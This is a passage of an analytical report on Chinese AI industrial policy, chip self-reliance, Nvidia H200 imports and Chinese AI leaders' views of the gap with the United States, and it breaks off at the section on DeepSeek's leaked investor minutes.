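A large state fund for AI already existed when Xi spoke. The industry and finance ministries jointly set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund. It dates from 17 January 2025 and has a registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China unveils AI driven investment firm*. Ma and Tan (2025) reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that the industry ministry's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, announced the fund at a news conference a week before the study session.

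Nearly all of the AI fund's money came from another state fund, the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The Big Fund has 344 billion yuan for the chip industry. Its largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance, and state banks and local government investment firms hold much of the rest, according to Fortune (2024). Zhang (2025) reported on the business site TMTPost that the Big Fund was the AI fund's only limited partner (an investor that puts in money but does not manage it) and supplied 60 billion yuan. That is about 17 percent of the Big Fund's capital.

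The AI fund's mandate is much broader than chips, so money set aside for chips may now go to robot companies. Zhang Jianhua, the ministry official who oversees the fund, told a conference in Shenzhen that it would buy stakes in companies working on computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and singled out "embodied AI", which mostly means robots. The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) reported that the fund would target early-stage projects.

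The Star also noted that the fund appeared days after Washington tightened its chip controls and blacklisted more than two dozen Chinese companies. Officials could hardly have designed a fund of this size in a few days, but the new controls may have influenced when they launched it. The fund cannot have resulted from the April speech.

Sixty billion yuan is about $8.2 billion, roughly 1 percent of the spending Chan said the American companies planned for 2026. The fund could help dozens of young companies, but it is too small to change the compute ratio much. The Big Fund is a better measure of state support for chips, and its record is uneven. Fortune wrote that earlier state efforts to build a chip industry had led to some notable failures and corruption scandals.

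### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

The State Council dated its AI Plus guidelines 21 August 2025 and published them five days later. Most of the text is about using AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines call for "smart terminal devices" and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to become a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The council did not define penetration, and it set no target for the quality of Chinese models or their distance from American ones. Chips get half a sentence in a later part on supporting measures.

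This matches the other half of Xi's message, its focus on applications. In the DigiChina collection, Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took a similar view to Chan's, arguing that Beijing thought it could win the competition with Washington through adoption. The speech's influence on the guidelines is harder to judge, because the premier had launched AI Plus more than a year earlier and the guidelines' opening paragraphs do not cite the study session.

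The connection is clearer in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The National People's Congress approved it on 12 March 2026, after the Party's Central Committee had decided its main points. Such a plan sets priorities and guides more detailed policies on industry, technology and trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The table traces Xi's requests through both documents, using the English text in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, from a project on Chinese legal reform.

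| Xi, April 2025 | AI Plus guidelines, August 2025 | Five-Year Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Basic AI theory, with several technical approaches | Breakthroughs in basic theory; a larger share of research spending for basic research |
| High-end chips | Support for new AI chips | "Unconventional measures" for integrated circuits; high-performance AI chips |
| Basic software | Software to go with the chips | The same measures for basic software; dependable software for AI chips |
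| Independent and controllable system | No such phrase in the passage on computing | An "independent, controllable, and coordinated" hardware and software ecosystem |
| Government procurement | Fuller use of state purchasing | More purchases of home-grown innovations; state purchase of computing services |
| Tax and finance | Fiscal support and long-term capital | A larger tax deduction for research; easier share listings and bond issues |

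The fourth row has the best evidence of a link, because Xi had asked for a system that was independent, controllable and able to work together, and the plan uses almost the same wording. The other rows could have come from the 2017 plan or from any of several documents since.

The plan is also more specific about chips than Xi was in April. It calls for perfecting mature manufacturing processes, improving advanced ones, speeding up work on equipment, materials and components, and developing high-performance processors and high-density memory. It also mentions stacking chips in three dimensions and combining electronics with optics, which might let Chinese companies partly make up for their weakness in advanced manufacturing.

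Foreign readers noticed the phrase "unconventional measures", also translated as "extraordinary measures". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connected it to AI and quantum technology. In the plan itself, the sentence containing the phrase names six priorities: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears instead in the next section, on scientific frontiers, where the language is calmer, so the drafters evidently thought the emergency was in the supply chain.

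They did not explain what the measures would be. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* found a clue in an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. The article cited the US CHIPS and Science Act and the European Chips Act as examples of governments using laws, huge subsidies and local production rules to compete for industries. This argument from precedent does not depend on any gap, so if it is sound, it applies equally to a country that is ahead.

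The government named semiconductors a "pillar industry" in its work report to the same session, along with aerospace, biotechnology and low-altitude aviation. Trivium expects this to bring more subsidies, cheap credit and state orders. The firm also noted that no document from the session openly ordered a sweeping replacement of foreign technology or a massive new subsidy programme.

### Xi's speeches in 2026

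On 9 February 2026 Xi visited a national information technology park in Beijing and called self-reliance in science and technology the "key" to building a great modern socialist country, according to Xinhua (2026). He explained this view much more fully on 8 July, when about 4,300 scientists and officials met for the national science awards and the assemblies of China's two main academies.

Xi followed the same order of argument as in April 2025. He first praised recent achievements, this time including major original results in AI, and said China was turning from a participant in world science into a leader. He then listed problems, followed by remedies. He wanted major projects in frontier fields such as AI and in "key fields" such as integrated circuits. He also wanted officials to use financial and industrial policy to get Chinese-developed products into use, so that their makers could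 improve them.

The Chinese text of this speech, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, does not contain the word *chaju* (gap). Xi said that original innovation was insufficient (不足) "in some fields". Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), dropped that qualification and said that China "still faces gaps in original innovation capacity". Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement* kept both the milder word and the qualification. The Chinese texts are therefore a better source for counting how often Xi admits to a gap.

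The speech makes one numerical comparison with other countries, which favours China. Xi said research spending reached 2.8 percent of the economy in 2025, passing the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time. He did not mention the United States, though in a separate speech to the science association, Cai Qi, another senior leader, spoke of intense competition between major countries.

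Xi's remarks about money changed most from his April 2025 speech. He complained of wasted research funds and duplicated projects, promised to punish corruption in grant applications and equipment purchases, and told local governments not to "blindly follow trends". Tan Tieniu had given a similar warning in 2018. By 2026 Xi had evidently concluded that some state money was being misdirected, which is a reason to doubt that more spending alone can close a gap.

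### Making chips and having to use them

If Chinese models are behind because their developers lack chips, making more chips is a sensible remedy. But factories take years to build, and requiring developers to use Chinese chips before those chips are as good as foreign ones could widen the gap in the meantime. Liu Qingfeng did not address this trade-off in 2023.

In the April readout, Xi asked for China to have its own chips and for the state to buy Chinese products. The readout contains no instruction to companies to stop buying foreign chips, but officials have gone further in practice. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), published by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, observed that Chinese leaders had pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware but had not applied similar pressure over distillation. The later dispute over whether companies should be free to buy Nvidia's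 H200 was also about the choice between foreign and domestic chips.

Blablová and Rahman, writing in July 2025, give the best public evidence on what would be lost in the switch. Huawei was then reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips that year, twice its reported 2024 output of the 910B. In theory, that many chips could perform about 10²⁸ operations a year, enough for some 150 training runs the size of GPT-5's if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right.

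The calculation that China had enough chips assumes perfect use. Dozens of developers share the supply, and they need much of it to run finished models for customers. Huawei's chips also had high defect rates, and large groups of them had historically reached only a small part of their theoretical speed. Blablová and Rahman concluded that the supply was too small and too scattered to train frontier models.

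Some of Huawei's supply also came from TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million of the main silicon dies in the 910B for Huawei's shell companies after the export controls began. TSMC says it complied with the rules, and it has stopped supplying the firm that placed the orders. Huawei's output in these years may therefore overstate what Chinese factories could make on their own.

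Software was a second obstacle. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has been used and debugged for more than fifteen years. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019, and developers complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their code. In January 2024 iFlytek's Spark 3.5 became the first large language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a reasoning model, Spark X1, followed a year later.

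Developers' choices are perhaps the best evidence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered large numbers of even the weakened H20. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei's older 910B had about a third of the speed of Nvidia's H100 and cost about a third as much, so price was not the main reason to prefer Nvidia, at least in that generation. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, where they could get them, for at least the next few years.

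All this is more than a year old, and the position has improved since. Chinese firms had 41 percent of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, so many customers now buy Chinese chips. Newer official figures are less helpful because they cover chips of all kinds. Sun (2026), in a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics, reported that China made 279.8 billion integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, 23.1 percent more than a year earlier. That is over 1.5 billion a day, so the great majority must be simple chips for products such as cars and appliances. Total output could have grown this much without any increase in AI processors.

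### The argument from a cut-off

Supporters of replacing foreign chips can accept all of this and still argue that a foreign supply is worth less than it seems, because someone else can cut it off. The 2025 freeze on H20 orders is a strong example. Washington relented after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person and warned that the company stood to lose $5.5 billion. A Chinese planner might welcome that result but would not want to depend on Huang's lobbying for five years.

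How far this reply goes depends on a few quantities, which an example with invented numbers can separate. Suppose a company's budget buys either 100 units of compute a year in foreign chips or 40 in Chinese ones. If Washington cuts off the supply, a company that has never adapted its software to Chinese chips gets only 10 units out of them in the first year. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off. A company that relies on foreign chips can then expect

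100(1 − *p*) + 10*p* units

on average. This is less than 40 only if *p* is greater than two thirds, so most companies would go on buying from Nvidia. But suppose that widespread use would improve the Chinese chips and their software until the same budget bought 70 units. The threshold then falls to one third.

The improvement is the strongest argument for the state to step in. Every company that struggles with CANN and reports its bugs makes it better for the next one. But the first company does the work while its competitors share the benefit, so without state support each would wait for the others. This is a standard reason for subsidising early customers, and the Five-Year Plan includes support for the first buyers of new equipment and software. Governments also tend to worry more about the worst case than the average, especially if they expect to use AI in a war.

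But none of this requires a ban on foreign chips. ByteDance and Tencent's division of labour gives Huawei a large market and many bug reports, while the two companies keep using the better chips for training. A company could also stockpile Nvidia chips to get through an interruption of a few months, like the one in 2025.

How much a strict rule hurts Chinese companies also depends on Washington. While the export controls keep the best chips out of China, companies told to buy Chinese lose little, because they have few alternatives. They lose more when the United States relaxes the controls, which is also when Chinese officials would most need the rule to protect Huawei's market. Subsidies and state orders for Chinese chips are therefore easy to defend. A ban on foreign chips for training is also defensible as insurance, but officials should admit that it would mean a longer lag behind the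 United States for some years.

### If the gap were zero

The case for Xi's remedy rests on the gap in chips rather than the gap in models. If a Chinese company released the best model in the world tomorrow but had trained it on Nvidia chips, the argument that China could be cut off would still hold, because Washington could stop the next shipment. The argument might even be stronger, since American politicians would have more reason to do so. If Huawei's chips instead became as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, companies would buy them without pressure, and most of the policy would be unnecessary even if Chinese models were still six months behind.

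Xi drew the same conclusion in earlier speeches, though his list of China's successes has grown with each one. In March 2013, nearly a decade before ChatGPT, he said that China could protect its economic and military security "only by mastering the core technology in one's own hands", as quoted in an opinion article in Nikkei Asia (2026). In his June 2024 *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, Xi (2024) again celebrated China's successes, admitted weaknesses in original innovation and talent, and called for self-sufficiency.

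Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, called the April 2025 session bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. He thought China and the United States had passed the point of no return in building separate AI systems, no matter how far Washington eased its export controls.

A smaller gap could still affect the pace, because officials who believed China was level would find it harder to justify "unconventional measures", and companies might get more freedom to buy what they liked. There is little sign of this in 2026. The researcher Meicen Sun told MIT FutureTech that five years earlier, Chinese science policymakers had felt they were still catching up and did not want to fall too far behind the United States. Many researchers found the new plan more confident, yet its language on chips is stronger. The Brussels think tank Bruegel interprets the plan's goal as making China the world's dominant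 technological power. If so, drawing level would be only a step towards it.

In the same plan, Chinese planners asked officials to "continuously strengthen competitive advantages" in rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China already dominates the world's supply of these metals.

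## Company leaders say in January 2026 that the gap may be widening

On 10 January 2026, two months before China's legislature approved the Five-Year Plan, some of the people who build the country's best models publicly discussed how far they were behind the United States. They spoke in Beijing at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University hosted with the model developer Zhipu. DeepSeek did not take part.

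The fullest English record of the talks is ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translation of a 40-page Chinese transcript cut to about half its length. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* covers the panel discussion in slightly different words.

### Tang Jie on open models

In ChinaTalk's translation of his talk, Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that "our gap might still be widening" because most American models were still closed. He said that China's recent open models might lead some people to think the country had overtaken the United States, but that Chinese developers were playing in open source "to make ourselves feel good".

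This is a fair criticism of rankings that include only open models, which leave out the strongest American models. It does not apply to Epoch AI's index or CAISI's tests, which also cover closed models. Epoch AI's lag at the end of 2025 was slightly above its average, so Tang had grounds to say that the gap had not narrowed. But CAISI's estimate of the gap fell by two months between May and July 2026. Measured in months, the gap does not seem to have grown in the half-year after Tang spoke.

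eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes Tang as giving a different reason, that American companies have many models they have not released. Customers can use a closed model without downloading it, whereas outsiders cannot use an unreleased one at all. No public test could confirm or refute this version of the claim. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the true gap would be wider than the public one only if the Americans were holding back larger advances.

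Tang had commercial reasons to say the opposite, which makes his admission more credible. Zhipu releases open models itself, and it had raised $560 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange that same month, according to John Liu's CNN article *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) attributed the warning about a growing gap to the speakers in general, but in the English transcripts only Tang applies it to models.

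### Lin Junyang's 20 percent

The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question, because speakers at such events are not supposed to be negative about everything. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said 20 percent and that even this was very optimistic.

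Lin's main reason was compute. He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours", but did not specify whether "ours" meant Alibaba's or China's. Outside figures are roughly consistent with his range. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 18 times as much compute as DeepSeek V3.1. According to Chan's spending figures, the four American companies together planned to spend about 37 times as much in 2026 as Alibaba planned to spend in an average year. Each of the four planned to spend about nine times as much as Alibaba.

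Lin was also worried about how companies used their compute. OpenAI and others put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models, he said, while serving customers took up most of what Chinese developers had. The ratio for research can therefore be much larger than the overall one:

research compute ratio = compute ratio × (US share spent on research ÷ Chinese share spent on research)

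In a hypothetical example, an American company has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese company has 5 units and needs 4.5 to serve customers, which leaves 0.5 for research. The American company has 20 times as much compute overall, but 100 times as much for research.

Several press reports changed Lin's figure or the question he was answering. CNN's Liu quoted him as saying "Below 20 percent", though both English transcripts give 20 percent. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also gave less than 20 percent, and changed the question to whether a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) gave 20 percent as the maximum chance that China would lead the next technical paradigm. eWeek attributed the estimate to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and start-ups,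 but nobody else on the panel gave a number, and Tencent's speaker disagreed with Lin.

The difference between 20 percent and "below 20" hardly matters, since Lin thought 20 was generous. The Decoder's change from leading the world to surpassing OpenAI and Anthropic matters more, because it makes Lin seem more pessimistic than he was. A Chinese company would have to surpass both to lead the world, but it could surpass both and still trail Google, so the chance of surpassing them is at least as high as the chance of leading. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported only a slim chance of "catching up", which is easier than surpassing them.

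### Yao Shunyu's conditions

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently joined Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". He argued that once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese companies copy it quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. The Decoder reported that Yao considered three to five years a realistic time to catch up, but that timeframe came from Li's question.

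The precedent is better evidence that Chinese companies can catch up than that they can lead. When Li asked earlier in the discussion which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao named OpenAI. Yao's optimism also depended on China making better chips, for which the main obstacles were lithography machines and software, and on Chinese developers finding more business customers, at home or abroad. Most important, it depended on more researchers taking risks.

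Yao used an example to explain why business customers matter. An employee has ten tasks a day. The best model can do eight or nine of them, and a weaker one five or six. The employee does not know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, and so has to check everything. Many Americans therefore pay $200 a month for the best model when the next best costs $20 or $50. If Yao is right, a modest gap in test scores can become a large gap in revenue, which pays for the next model's compute.

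Yao said that Chinese teams could work out a proven technique within months, but that they paid too much attention to leaderboards and were reluctant to try problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knew whether a solution existed. A team that starts only after someone else has succeeded will always lag somewhat, however many chips it owns. But Yao did not think Chinese labs were far behind in their understanding of the field. OpenAI had started in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, so the later start might explain much of the difference.

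### Different causes, different requests

| Speaker | Causes of the gap | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Weaker research, especially in company labs | More time for researchers to innovate, possibly with government help |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | Too little compute, most of it needed for customers; cautious investors | Designing models and chips together |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Chip production, weak business demand, too few risk-takers | Better lithography and software, more business customers, bolder research |
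| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Businesses' reluctance to pay | Learning from Palantir, the American software company, how to fit AI to each business |
| Li Guangmi, moderator | None given | More capital, and more compute for young researchers |

Tang's appeal to the government was mild, and he did not ask for chips or subsidies. He took up Lin's remark about delivery work and said the state might be able to help give people like Lin more room for creative work. Geopolitechs' version adds that officials could clarify the roles of large companies and start-ups. Tang called simply scaling up the dumbest way to improve a model, although he agreed that it worked, and proposed measuring how much intelligence a developer gains for each unit of investment.

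Lin's suggestion came from a missed opportunity. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still use the same basic design, the transformer, in three years, the time the team needed to bring out a chip. He replied that he did not know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models did still use the transformer, and he regretted not having pushed the chip team harder. He hoped that scarcity might now force Chinese companies to design the next model and the next chip together.

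Li, the moderator, made the plainest request for compute. In ChinaTalk's translation, Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute so that young researchers could use GPUs (the chips that train and run models) for three to five years. Li said China might then produce several equivalents of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In Geopolitechs's version, Li asked for compute and patience but did not mention capital.

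More chips would ease the shortage that Lin described, but would do little about customers who will not pay. They might reduce caution somewhat, because a laboratory with spare chips can risk experiments that fail. Tang said that a few years earlier, universities had one GPU or none when companies had 10,000. He thought the difference might now be only about tenfold, and expected more new ideas from academic researchers as a result.

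### The H200 between two governments

The summit took place while Beijing was deciding whether to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips but more than six times as powerful as the H20, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

On 8 December 2025, Washington approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers, on condition that the US government received 25 percent of the revenue (Wang and Delach, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*). By 11 December, Law (2025) had reported that the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed.

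In January the US government set terms for selling the chips to China, including laboratory tests and a cap at half the number sold to American customers. In the days after the summit, eWeek reported that Chinese officials had urged some companies to pause their purchases, while Semafor reported that Beijing was about to approve imports. Later that month Chinese officials allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order about 400,000 chips, according to MERICS. But the approvals did not lead to purchases at first. Beijing considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with every order, and in February the State Department delayed the American licences with a security review.

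By spring Beijing had become the main obstacle to H200 imports. Nvidia restarted production of the chip in March after receiving Chinese orders, and Tencent signalled that it would buy. On 29 April Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, said that Chinese AI needed independent innovation to withstand "any containment or suppression". Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) used the speech to explain why imports had not arrived. A commentary from Fudan University cited a Reuters report from May that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

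In July Beijing reportedly decided to ration Nvidia's H200 chips. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) cited a report that imports could total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested early in the year. Companies would be allowed to use them only for training and only on public data, and would have to run their finished models on Chinese chips. A week later the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

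By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. These numbers come from unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. The company's chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only generally about national security changing its markets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

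The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Kress said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but Chinese companies were ordering a less powerful Nvidia card at a list price of roughly $11,700. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales elsewhere, or the stockpile estimate may be too high.

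### Were the speakers lobbying?

Semafor reported that one China technology analyst thought the speakers at AGI-Next were trying to persuade Beijing to allow H200 purchases. It did not name the analyst or give any evidence.

The timing is consistent with lobbying for chips. The speakers stressed a shortage of compute a month after Washington's decision, while Beijing was still making its own. Two of the companies on the panel, Alibaba and Tencent, were among the first three to get permission, so they clearly wanted the chips. MERICS observed that Chinese technology companies had "cautiously signaled" their need for Nvidia chips because the subject was politically sensitive, so a lobbyist might well have talked about compute in general without naming Nvidia.

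The speakers' remarks fit less well with the idea that they were lobbying for chip imports. In the two English versions of the panel, nobody mentions Nvidia, the H200 or export controls, though ChinaTalk's cuts could have removed such a remark. Lin gave his estimate only after Li had asked twice. Lin and Yao proposed Chinese hardware remedies, and a good lobbyist for imports would be unlikely to draw attention to lithography or to designing chips at home. Tang's warning was about closed models.

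The January approvals are weak evidence that the summit influenced anyone. Officials had already asked Alibaba and Tencent directly about their needs in December, so a public hint in January would have added little. ByteDance had nobody on the panel but got permission in the same batch as Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek, which stayed away from the summit, later received conditional approval, according to CNN's Liu.

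Lin may still have hoped that officials were listening, but the idea that he and the others were lobbying is a guess based on timing, and it explains only a small part of what they said. Their motives also have no bearing on whether they were right, and Lin's compute ratio agrees with outside estimates.

### Buying American chips or replacing them

If Chinese developers really do have a tenth or less of their American rivals' compute, a supporter of imports can conclude that they should buy the best chips on sale. In the invented example, the Chinese company had 5 units of compute and only 0.5 left for research. If it buys 5 more units and uses them all for research, the American company's lead falls from 20 times to 10 times in total compute, and from 100 times to about nine times in research compute. A fairly small purchase can therefore make a large difference to research, provided that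 the company does not have to use the new chips to serve customers.

Even 10,000 H200s would be useful. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, a company could complete a training run as large as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 in a little over six months. With 100,000 chips, it would need less than three weeks. Some people in the Chinese chip industry accept this argument. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the industry's trade association, said that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research.

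A supporter of replacement can start from the same shortage and say that it shows how much harm a foreign supplier can do. Wang and Delach found four arguments of this kind in Chinese commentary:

- Washington could withdraw the H200 as suddenly as it withdrew the H20. The state newspaper *Economic Daily* wrote in December 2025 that a temporary relaxation could not restore trust.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed orders and feedback.
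- Nvidia's chips might contain hidden means of tracking them or shutting them down. China's internet regulator summoned the company over this in July 2025, and Nvidia denied any wrongdoing.
- Developers who kept writing for CUDA would find it more expensive to switch later.

None of these arguments contradicts Lin's figure. The two sides differ over how long they are prepared to wait and how likely they think another cut-off is. The H200's history supports the worry about unreliable supply, though Beijing itself kept the chips out for much of 2026.

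With its July ration, Beijing is trying to satisfy both sides. The ration reserves Nvidia chips for training, as ByteDance and Tencent had already planned to do, which also addresses the problem Lin described. But the quantities have been too small to meet demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

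Restricting the H200 has not made the largest buyers give up Nvidia either. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with American export rules, but they also use CUDA, so the companies' software will still depend on Nvidia.

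## DeepSeek's founder on what the gap consists of, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek sent nobody to the January summit, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. His views on the gap are known mainly from an interview in July 2024 and the minutes of a meeting with investors in May 2026. The minutes leaked two months after the meeting. In the interview, he said Chinese companies were short of confidence rather than capital. According to the minutes, he told investors that every difference between Chinese and American AI was due to compute.

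### Originality and imitation

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. He founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money and its 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open model so cheap to run that ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies cut their prices. Two months later Liang gave a long interview to an offshoot of the business site 36Kr. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* contains an English translation.

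Liang told the interviewer that people often put China one or two years behind, "but the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." A company that waits for others to invent something and then copies it will always be behind by however long the copying takes. Yao Shunyu made a similar point at the 2026 summit.

Liang's example was Llama, Meta's open model, whose design most Chinese companies had copied. He thought copying it was reasonable for anyone who wanted to launch a product quickly. But he estimated that Llama was two generations behind the best models in training efficiency and running costs, so companies that used its design were behind too.

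Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers might need twice as much compute as the world's best because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Together, the two gaps would mean four times the compute for the same result. He did not explain how he had arrived at either figure.

This fourfold figure measures efficiency, so it has to be combined with the compute ratio:

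effective ratio = compute ratio × efficiency ratio

If an American company had ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and used it four times as efficiently, it would have 40 times as much effective compute. Better methods at the Chinese company could reduce that lead to ten times without any new chips. This is the strongest part of Liang's case for original research, because it applies even to someone who cares only about catching up.

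Liang cited V2 as evidence that a Chinese company could do such research. Its new form of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the words before it, needed only 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual design. The idea came from a young researcher's own interest, and a team then spent months making it work. Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the company's chips without approval.

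He thought other Chinese companies could afford to work like this, given the profits of ByteDance and Tencent, but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people. He said that when ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and large companies decided the gap was too big and turned to applications.

But Liang did not think confidence was enough. Asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He also said many Chinese chip projects struggled because they lacked a community of developers and learned about new technology second-hand.

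### His case for open models

The interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek if it published its inventions. Liang replied that secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology is changing fast, and that keeping its models closed had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He said DeepSeek's protection was a team that kept learning. In his view, DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and doing so earned the company respect and pleased its researchers, who like to see others build on their work. He also wanted other companies to build products on DeepSeek's models, so that DeepSeek could concentrate on research.

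A temporary lead can still be worth a lot of money, and Liang himself said that copying Nvidia's chips would take time and money even though, in theory, they contained no secrets. DeepSeek could ignore this in 2024 because High-Flyer funded the company.

By 2026 Liang also had a commercial argument. DeepSeek set its prices so that a batch of new hardware paid for itself in ten months, according to leaked minutes excerpted at length in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), in the newspaper National Business Daily. Liang said other companies could download the same model but could not run it as cheaply, so they would make no money at that price. A developer that wanted much higher profits would have to charge more, and competitors could then use its open model to undercut it. The argument therefore works only for a company that runs its models unusually cheaply and accepts a moderate profit.

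### What R1 changed

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in China and the United States. The company also published a paper on how to train such a model by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, as Zhao (2025) explained in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* for the state broadcaster CGTN.

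R1 was much better evidence for Liang's view than V2 had been, since researchers and investors in Silicon Valley were now studying a Chinese method. But R1 was still partly an imitation. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked when it previewed o1 four months earlier, and DeepSeek found its own way to a similar result.

Officials had noticed Liang before R1 made him famous. On the day of R1's release, he spoke at a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang was collecting opinions on the draft government work report, so he must have been invited earlier. In February he appeared at a televised meeting with Xi Jinping, after which he was seldom seen in public, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, described him as "now a national hero in China".

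CGTN's article appeared a week after R1. Zhao chose passages from Liang's interviews on originality and imitation, the need for freedom in research, and the community of developers behind Nvidia. The article omits the fourfold compute estimate and the remark about chip bans. Readers who knew Liang only from these extracts would have thought that the problem was mainly attitude, and that R1 seemed to have solved it.

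There is little evidence that Liang's argument affected policy. In April 2025, Xi asked for more basic research and for companies to lead it, which fits the argument. But Chinese leaders had been asking for basic research since 2017, and the readout did not mention DeepSeek.

### The leaked minutes

On the night of 22 July 2026, a document of more than 30,000 characters began circulating in China. It appeared to be the minutes of a nearly four-hour meeting at which Liang answered investors' questions about DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The business outlet Yicai reported on it the next day. Zhang noted in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were genuine.

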